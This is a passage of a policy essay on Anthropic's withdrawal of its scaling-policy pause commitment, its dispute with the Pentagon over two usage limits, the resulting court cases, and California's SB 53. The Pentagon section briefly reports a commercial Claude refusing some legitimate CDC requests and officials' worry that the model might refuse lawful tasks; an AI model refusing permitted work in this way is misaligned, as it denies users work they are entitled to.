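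Hubinger made the fullest public case in October 2023, in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He disclosed his employer and his part in the drafting. His argument ran as follows:

1. Anyone who wants a pause, and not a permanent stop, must have some condition in mind for ending it.
2. A scaling policy can state that condition, along with the test results that start the pause. A company or government can act on this more easily than on a general call to slow down.
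3. Companies adopt such policies first, and governments then use them as the basis for binding regulation.
4. The strictest conditions apply only to future models, so companies will accept them now. People give up possible future gains more readily than present ones.

The fourth step also explains why such a promise may fail. If a company accepts a burden because it is distant, its acceptance is weak evidence of what it will do when the burden arrives. Hubinger's answer was for regulation to take over from the voluntary promises. A reviewer of his post wrote in early 2025 that voluntary policies alone were unlikely to make companies pause, and that the post's title would be roughly right only for policies enforced by law. Hubinger replied that government action had been part of his plan from the start.

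Hubinger's replies to critics caused more trouble. One critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, for how long, or what would let it continue. Hubinger answered that the critic seemed not to have read the policy, quoted the conditions from it, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy takes". Habryka then argued that the security conditions were a checklist the company could complete whenever it chose, so they were unlikely ever to force a halt. Hubinger granted that the commitment was fairly weak as a pause, but maintained that Anthropic had committed to stop in some circumstances and that there was a reasonable chance it would have to.

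Habryka set up a prediction market on whether there would be a security pause lasting at least a month. Traders at one point put the chance at 35%, but by April 2026, according to thezvi, it was about zero. The earlier figure suggests that some people who followed the argument closely thought a pause was a real possibility, though an online market isn't a survey.

After the withdrawal, the two men resumed the argument in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Hubinger said he had only corrected a false claim about what the policy contained, and had never claimed that Anthropic would leave it unchanged. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share her private messages, then amends its privacy policy and shares them. He added that their market had no exception for a change of policy.

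Hubinger was right that the policy listed conditions for a pause. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and a full answer would have mentioned that the company could change those conditions. Hubinger's tone made this worse, because readers who saw one doubter called lazy had a reason to keep their own doubts to themselves. The reply was clumsy in Ashforth and Gibbs's sense, and critics could quote it once the promise was withdrawn.

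Habryka reports that Anthropic employees privately told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast, so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. He says they mentioned revising the policy as they learned more, but never said that it depended on other companies adopting one too. There are no public records of these conversations, but Thomas accepts that many employees, including himself, presented the commitments as more ironclad than they turned out to be, and he calls this poor judgement. Karnofsky holds Anthropic responsible for the impression of a binding promise, and GovAI faults it for failing to correct that impression. Because a critic and two insiders agree on the main point, Habryka's account is probably broadly right.

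### What listeners relied on

A promise can mislead people without changing what they do, so the harm depends partly on how they acted because they believed it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, put four claims to Thomas in an exchange that thezvi reproduced.

| Claimed use of the commitments | Thomas's answer |
|---|---|
| To dismiss critics | He expected that this had happened, but thought Hubinger's quoted reply a bad example |
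| To recruit staff worried about safety | They played some role, though talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities mattered more |
| To argue for voluntary promises when governments were open to stricter rules | The aim was to make regulation easier by showing that such promises worked |
| To attract investors worried about safety | He declined to discuss fundraising |

Thomas's second answer is the best evidence of reliance, since an employee has little reason to invent it. It also points to an earlier disappointment. Ruben Bloom recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that he should worry less because the company would not push the frontier. After Anthropic did push it, the case for trusting the company came to depend on its scaling policy. To people who had followed both episodes, the 2026 withdrawal looked like part of a pattern.

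Habryka also describes a change in other people's strategy. When he warned them that China could steal the weights of any powerful American model, they would reply that this must be preventable, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. But another participant, who had spoken to many people about defending weights against governments, had never heard any of them cite Anthropic's policy. Habryka replied that he mainly meant people outside computer security, who could not judge for themselves whether the promise was feasible.

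His largest claim is that roughly 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding went into plans built around conditional commitments, including tests that could trigger them. Karnofsky disputed this, replying that work on testing for dangerous capabilities began before the idea of if-then commitments and has other uses. METR's head also doubted that her organisation had taken many experienced researchers away from other technical safety work. The two sides argued over which researchers to count, but neither produced a systematic count.

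Karnofsky wrote in another comment that he could not recall seeing such reliance first-hand, and that he was surprised by how few people had given specifics about who promised what and who made plans because of it. His challenge is fair, but people rarely record why they took a job or dropped a campaign, so the lack of specifics is weak evidence that nobody relied on the promise.

### How critics reacted

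Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic should never have published it. He wanted the company held accountable for breaking its promise, but thought pausing merely to keep it would look like self-sabotage. He would prefer Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, for reasons unrelated to the old policy.

thezvi praised the company for admitting the change before it was about to break the rule. He still judged that the broken promises would make future coordination harder. In his view Anthropic now has only intentions, and its staff should stop using the word "committed". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had just used the word in assuring TIME that the company would match or exceed competitors who were transparently doing the right thing. Kaplan also denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Karnofsky, by contrast,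 described dropping the implied promise to pause as the biggest change in the policy and took much of the responsibility. His account leaves critics less to expose.

thezvi also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. A few months later the company stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. That pause covered only part of its training, so it isn't clear that it meets his test.

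Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever had faith in the policy. He claimed that AI companies break expensive safety promises as soon as they have to keep them, and could recall one partial exception, at DeepMind. The ASL-3 safeguards are evidence against such a broad claim, because Anthropic promised them in advance and then built them at some expense. His claim fits better with promises that would have stopped a company's main work.

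The GovAI researchers reacted badly at first but became more positive as they studied the new Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They understood why others were sceptical, and thought Anthropic could rebuild trust only by following its new policy. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

The more people had trusted Anthropic, the more trust they could lose. Yudkowsky had none to withdraw, and GovAI had never thought a pause likely. But a reader who commented on thezvi's post had believed the promise and would no longer take any of the company's statements at face value. The same reader was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for what the reader saw as laughing at the idea of safety.

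### The case for an open retreat

Karnofsky disliked seeing people treat the policy as a "sacred cow", so that any loosening looked dishonourable whatever its merits. He had always considered it a first attempt, and writes that he would have pressed for a far less ambitious policy at the start if he had expected changes to be so hard. He wants readers to judge each revision without a presumption for or against change. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy at will, since he had spent about a year pushing this revision through.

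He gives several reasons for acting early. The old requirements were distorting the company's work every day. Competitors would have taken a last-minute change as a sign that any safety promise lapses once it becomes inconvenient. Keeping the old text while everyone followed a new plan would have left staff with two incompatible sets of priorities. The old text was also misleading, since he does not believe such a policy would make any leading company pause for long. He thinks regulators who conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies will be right.

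This is a good case for withdrawing a promise that nobody intends to keep, but it doesn't settle what the company owes the people who believed it. thezvi replies that public anger was what enforced the promise. No court could enforce it, so if people don't object when a company breaks it, the company has little reason to keep the next one.

An invented example illustrates both men's worries. Suppose a promise brings a developer benefits worth 10, in trust and recruitment, but there is a 30% chance that keeping it will later mean a loss of 40. If the penalty for breaking it is 20, the developer will break it when that happens. Its expected loss is only 6, so it makes the promise. If the penalty is 50, the developer would keep the promise, but the expected loss of 12 exceeds the benefits, so it never makes the promise. This is Karnofsky's worry about ambition. If the penalty is still 50 but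 the chance of trouble is 20%, the expected loss is 8, so the developer makes the promise and keeps it. Heavier penalties therefore lead developers to make fewer promises but keep them more reliably.

In the low-penalty case, outsiders who understood the developer's incentives would know that it would abandon the promise as soon as keeping it became burdensome, so they would give it little credit. The developer gets the full 10 only if outsiders don't understand those incentives. Habryka makes roughly this complaint when he argues that Anthropic's employees gained social approval from a promise that was weaker than it sounded.

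### Experiments on backing down

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz measured the penalty for backing down in foreign policy. He asked more than 1,100 American adults about a crisis in which one country invades another. Some read that the president stayed out, and others read that he threatened force and then did nothing. The invader succeeded in both versions, yet disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The penalty grew when he had escalated further before backing down, and politically active people reacted especially strongly. Many who disapproved worried about the country's reputation.

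Anthropic's audience resembles the active citizens more than the general public, since most of those who protested had followed the policy for years. The comparison also suggests that people react worse to the withdrawal of a rule that has been repeatedly defended, as they did in Tomz's experiment when a leader backed down after escalating. But his respondents read a short invented story and lost nothing themselves. People who chose an employer because of a promise might react much more strongly, while most of Anthropic's customers may never have heard of the pause commitment.

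A good reason can reduce the penalty. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested similar stories in which some presidents said new information had changed their minds. Respondents punished these presidents considerably less than those who backed down without giving that reason.

Anthropic can only partly excuse the withdrawal as a response to new information. Its staff learned from experience that precise thresholds were hard to set years ahead and that tests gave ambiguous results. Sam Bowman, one of its researchers, also admitted that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be. But Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news, and Habryka had long predicted that the company would change its hardest security requirements before it had to meet them. Someone who raised that doubt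 and was told it was ignorant will not see the outcome as new information.

*Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009) reports three experiments on how people react when a firm's statements about social responsibility conflict with its conduct. Participants saw more hypocrisy when the statement came before the conduct than when it came after. Making the early statement more abstract reduced the effect, as did inoculation, in which the firm warns people in advance that its conduct may sometimes disappoint them.

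The first result is a problem for any safety framework, because a promise about future models has to come before the conduct. The second gives developers an incentive to make vague promises, which damage their reputation less when broken but also tell outsiders less about what the developers will do. Inoculation is more useful. Anthropic had published warnings in the policy's right of revision and escape clause. Employees who told doubters that the policy was binding undermined those warnings, and people who learned about the policy from employees may never have noticed them.

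All three studies used short written scenarios, and none concerned AI. No published survey appears to have measured trust in an AI developer before and after it gave up a safety commitment. The evidence on Anthropic comes mostly from people who chose to comment in public, and they tend to have strong feelings. It shows that some informed outsiders lost trust, but not how many did or how much they lost.

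### Whether aspirational talk can improve conduct

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defend organisations that announce ideals they have not yet reached. They argue that talk is a kind of action. When managers describe the company they want to run, they give employees and critics a standard to cite against them, and this can gradually improve what the company does. If audiences treat every gap between words and conduct as hypocrisy, companies will talk only about what they have already achieved and will aim lower.

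Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often the pull is strong enough. Karnofsky's account of ASL-3 is a fairly good example of that pull, because staff coordinated around a goal that their leaders had publicly backed. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to give the new Roadmap similar force. thezvi agrees that aspirations help, but thinks they are weak once a company decides it no longer wants to pursue them.

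By April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned long-shot research projects and finished an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. These goals were easy to meet within weeks, and neither required the company to give up anything it wanted. Anthropic will find it harder to keep to the Roadmap when a goal conflicts with a model release.

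## When a government challenges a developer's fixed limits

In the week that Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, it refused to remove two other rules that the Pentagon wanted gone. Its terms barred the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. After Anthropic refused, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

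### From contract to ultimatum

Most of the facts are undisputed, and Judge Rita Lin sets them out in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations, but the two limits had always applied to them. The Pentagon nonetheless gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

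In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

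Amodei (2026) refused publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that needed to phase it out up to six months. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade every military contractor to do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a new draft, saying they were "very close". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its leaders to remove Anthropic's products. They had 180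 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier should not decide how the military acts within the law. Congress writes the laws and commanders answer to an elected president, so a company that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision away from people whom voters can remove. Hegseth called this a "veto power" over military operations. Michael also claimed that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Officers could hardly rely on getting an exception that way during combat.

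The Pentagon also worried that Claude might refuse a task when lives depended on it. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Early in 2026 an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but officials could reasonably wonder whether it would object to a later one.

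Defenders of the Pentagon accept that a company may refuse to sell. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, distinguishes refusing to sell from selling a product the military depends on while keeping control over its lawful use. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell suggested that the limits were unnecessary. According to WFMD, he said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

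### Anthropic's argument

Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but argued that current models were too unreliable to power them. In an invented example, a model that identifies targets correctly 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and with no human involved, nobody would catch them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

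Amodei argued that the law on surveillance is incomplete. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life across the whole population. A promise to obey the law would leave the Pentagon free to do this. Parnell's assurance might not cover it either, because some of what Amodei called mass surveillance is currently legal.

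Amodei rejected the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto. He wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he described the limits as covering broad areas of use, with operational decisions left to the military. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. The company also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

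The case for the weapons limit weakens as models improve, and the Pentagon already tests each new model before using it. Anthropic could perhaps have offered to lift the limit once a model passed an agreed test. The surveillance limit is harder to negotiate, because no test result would fill a gap in the law. The Pentagon can fairly argue that Congress should fill it, though Anthropic can reply that Congress has not, and that a company need not sell its product for every purpose lawmakers have failed to prohibit.

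### Two courts

Anthropic won its California suit over one designation and the wider bans, but lost its Washington suit over the other designation.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct the law covers | Sabotage, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, or otherwise manipulating a system |
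| Why the government acted, according to the court | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans blocked | Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its supply chain |

Lin found that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not change it, switch it off or see how anyone used it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all ties with the company.

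In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the supply chain risk. He reasoned that training Claude to refuse tasks manipulates its function, and that Anthropic's motives don't matter under this law. RedState reports that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat.

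The judges treated Claude's unpredictability in opposite ways. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei had cited much the same unpredictability to justify the weapons limit. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so Lin asked why it had singled out Anthropic.

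The Washington ruling could affect more than these two limits. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so officials could describe many ordinary safeguards as manipulation. A developer could reduce this risk by agreeing with the government in advance on what its model will refuse, but it would then have to negotiate its safeguards with a customer that can punish it for disagreeing.

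By late November 2026 the dispute was unresolved. Lin's injunction still blocked the wider bans, but the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

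### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the sanctions on Anthropic. Hegseth's January order probably required that agreement to include the "any lawful use" term. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei described a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on, and dismissed it as "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. He added that even OpenAI had come to describe the deal as confusing.

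An angry memo by a competitor is weak evidence about OpenAI's terms. If Amodei's description was roughly right, though, OpenAI chose technical safeguards, while Anthropic wanted a written prohibition. Anthropic could not enforce that prohibition technically and might never find out if it was broken. A technical safeguard could block a forbidden use without anyone having to report it, provided that it worked and the customer could not remove it. But a safeguard that allows every lawful use would still allow any surveillance permitted by the gap in the law.

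### Firmness, publicity or politics

The two limits had existed for about two years without trouble, so their firmness alone cannot explain the challenge. The Pentagon then decided that every AI contract must permit any lawful use, a requirement that Anthropic's fixed limits could not meet. A compromise may still have been possible, since Anthropic had already dropped its other restrictions and Michael thought the two sides were close to a deal even after the designation.

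Katsas concluded that the refusal caused the sanctions. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his timeline. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. They imposed the sanctions only when the talks broke down over the contract term.

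Lin concluded that publicity was a substantial cause of the designation. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without going public. Lin was unconvinced, partly because the lawyers also claimed that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said, a concern that would have applied even if the company had accepted the term.

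The government acted the day after Amodei's statement of 26 February, which was both the final refusal and a public criticism. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the government was responding to the refusal or to the criticism.

A refused contract term is a good reason for the Pentagon to find another supplier, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. But the refusal does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has nothing to do with weapons, also had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor had to end unrelated business with Anthropic. These wider measures make more sense as an attempt to make an example of the company. Both courts may therefore be partly right, since Lin was also judging the wider bans, while Katsas was judging only the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from its own supply chain.

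Politics probably made the response harsher. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth attacked its "Silicon Valley ideology". In his leaked memo, Amodei blamed the company's fixed limits, its support for AI regulation and its failure to support Trump. These causes are hard to separate, because Anthropic's political reputation came partly from its public statements about AI. A better test would be how the administration treated a friendly developer that publicly refused the same term.

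On balance, Anthropic's firm limits probably lost it the contract, while publicity and political hostility turned that loss into a government-wide ban. Another developer might conclude that it should keep similar limits but stay quiet about them. After the Washington ruling, Lyskawa (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* that contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Staying quiet might protect them from retaliation, but it would also prevent outsiders from supporting or criticising their limits.

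### Who supported Anthropic and who left

The sanctions led more than 100 businesses to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, including 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. These were the company's own forecasts, and Lin's first injunction in March prevented much of the damage. The customers seem to have feared the government's reaction, so their doubts do not show that they disliked the limits.

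The government argued that Anthropic's reputation had not suffered, and cited news reports from April and June of its growing revenue. Lin gave these little weight because her injunction was already in force by then. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation to date, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Investors were willing to own a company in conflict with the Pentagon, though they may have thought its other business was worth far more than its military contracts.

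The shares fell back towards their offer price the next morning, when Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) links the fall to his remarks, but one morning's trading cannot show that they caused it.

Other parts of the government evidently still wanted to work with Anthropic despite the sanctions and the Pentagon's objection to its limits. In April, White House officials discussed collaborating on Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

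Among organised groups, Anthropic had far more support than the government. In the Washington case, outsiders filed fifteen briefs for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The support from OpenAI and Google employees is the most striking, because their companies stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

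But people who file briefs choose to take part, and many of these groups had their own reasons to oppose the sanctions. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings. In the same case, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the punishment would discourage professional debate. Someone could agree with them and still think Anthropic's limits were wrong. The briefs show broad opposition to punishing a supplier in this way, and weaker support for the limits themselves. They are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

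### Limits on use and limits on development

Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Nobody has established a link between the two. Karnofsky had been pushing to replace the old policy since February 2025, months before the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions, and Lin does not mention the policy in her account of the negotiations. The two events also involved different rules, so they were not tests of the same promise.

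A limit on use restricts what customers may do with a finished model, while a pause commitment restricts the developer's own work. Anthropic could keep the two military limits while selling Claude to everyone else and training its successors, but a long pause would have stopped that training.

The two rules also have different results when only one developer follows them. If Anthropic refuses to support mass surveillance, the Pentagon can buy another company's model for it, but the refusal still keeps Anthropic's own product from being used. A developer that pauses alone may also fail to prevent the harm, and it falls behind its competitors.

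The dispute is therefore evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that AI companies break expensive safety promises as soon as they have to keep them. Anthropic kept the limits when it expected to lose a contract and possibly billions of dollars in other business. The dispute is much weaker evidence that the company would keep a promise to stop training. Anthropic had reserved the right in its policy to change the rules as it learned more, whereas Amodei treated the military limits as a matter of conscience and said publicly that threats would not change them. After that, backing down would have been embarrassing even if the Pentagon had offered reasonable terms.

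## What changes when the law enforces a developer's own rules

Anthropic could drop its pause commitment and keep its military limits because both decisions were its own. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, though the developer still writes that framework and can change it.

### What California requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI models. Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states.

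California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

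The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer also has continuing duties:

- when it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played;
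- every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state a confidential summary of risks from internal use;
- it must review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.

The last duty leaves the developer free to change the framework without getting anyone's consent or giving advance notice. A board could remove a safeguard on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. SB 53 therefore hardens a framework through outside enforcement but lets the developer keep the revision procedure as soft as it likes.

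A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The law excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but has no similar exception for breaking the framework. On a plain reading, a developer that honestly misunderstood its own rule could still be fined for breaking it.

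SB 53 also lets employees who assess or manage these risks report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and it bars the developer from retaliating. Before SB 53, an engineer at Anthropic who objected to a convenient reading of the policy might have had to complain to the officer who had adopted it. She can now go to the state if the law covers her job. An engineer whose job isn't covered and who notices unprotected weights would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

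The law would matter little in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

### What legislators took out

Earlier versions of the bill would have required more. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows how the wording changed, and analyses by the California Legislature and the California State Assembly list other amendments. According to the Assembly's analysis, several of these were made to answer the bill's opponents.

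| Subject | Earlier version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | A protocol describing its testing "in specific detail" | A framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Misleading statements | Prohibited | Prohibited unless reasonable and made in good faith |
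| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries |

The first two amendments matter most for how rigid safety rules are. Requiring specific detail would have limited how vague a framework could be, and an auditor could have found breaches that leave no public trace.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Its penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones.

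Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, which would fill one of the gaps in California's law. Without an auditor, an attorney general has to learn about a breach from published documents, incident reports or an employee. But if the auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, they will pass a developer that follows useless rules, as Anthropic's annual reviewers would.

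The European Union's AI Act covers more models than California's law and allows much larger fines. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework with measurable tiers of risk and to say what level of risk they would accept. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

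### Two sentences under the law

An invented example shows how enforcement can reward vague wording. One developer writes in its framework:

> We will not release a model that reaches our cyber threshold until its safeguards block at least 95% of the attacks in our published test.

Another writes:

> Before we release a highly capable model, we apply the safeguards that we consider appropriate to its risks.

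Both developers release a model that is over the threshold and whose safeguards block 93% of the attacks. The first has broken its framework, and its own test result proves it. To win a case against the second, the Attorney General would have to show that the company did not really consider its safeguards appropriate.

Suppose each developer does this once a year, and a proven breach leads to the full $1 million fine. If the state has an 80% chance of proving its case against the first developer and a 2% chance against the second, their expected fines are $800,000 and $20,000. The public is equally protected in both cases. The first developer can cut its expected fines by $780,000 a year by adopting the second developer's wording, and SB 53 requires only that it publish a justification for the change.

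Suppose that improving the safeguards to 95% would delay the first developer's release and lose it $50 million. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would be only a fiftieth of that loss, so it would not persuade the developer to wait. For the smallest company subject to the main duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A fine that is too small to make a developer keep an expensive promise can still lead its lawyers to delete the promise.

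The incentive changes if the law also sets minimum content for every framework, such as a measurable standard for release. The vague sentence would then be a violation, and the second developer would gain nothing from it. That developer might still choose an easy standard, such as blocking 70% of attacks. Legislators could prevent that by choosing the number themselves, but they would then be setting technical standards for models that change every few months.

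SB 53 sets a low minimum. A framework that ignored thresholds would not comply, but one with the vague sentence probably would, because that sentence describes how the developer approaches safeguards. The EU Code goes further by requiring measurable tiers, although the developer still has considerable freedom in setting them.

Vague wording is also risky, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If internal messages showed that the second developer's staff had thought the safeguards inadequate, its vague statement could be used against it. A precise promise may also attract customers and recruits, which could easily be worth more than $780,000 a year.

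### Frameworks since the law took effect

There is little evidence so far that developers have responded this way. The softer wording that Stelling and colleagues found at Google DeepMind and xAI dates from August and September 2025, before Newsom signed the bill. The companies may have anticipated the law, but they had other reasons to loosen their commitments, including competition.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives mixed evidence on whether legal enforcement leads developers to weaken their own rules. Version 3.0 removed the pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, as one would expect if the company feared enforcement. But Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since February 2025, and versions 3.1 and 3.4 later made the threshold for automated research more precise.

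Anthropic's use of two documents makes this evidence harder to interpret. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under SB 53, and it continues to describe the RSP as voluntary. If that separation holds, Anthropic can put a precise threshold in the RSP without giving the Attorney General new grounds to fine it. The greater precision of versions 3.1 and 3.4 is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic writes rules that it could be punished for breaking. Later revisions of the Frontier Compliance Framework will be better evidence.

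There is a good argument for keeping voluntary commitments in a separate document from legally enforceable ones, because a developer can then set ambitious goals without its lawyers removing everything it might fail to achieve. The drawback is that the better-known promises may be the unenforceable ones. Someone who joins Anthropic because of the RSP could easily assume that the promises she read there are enforceable under SB 53.

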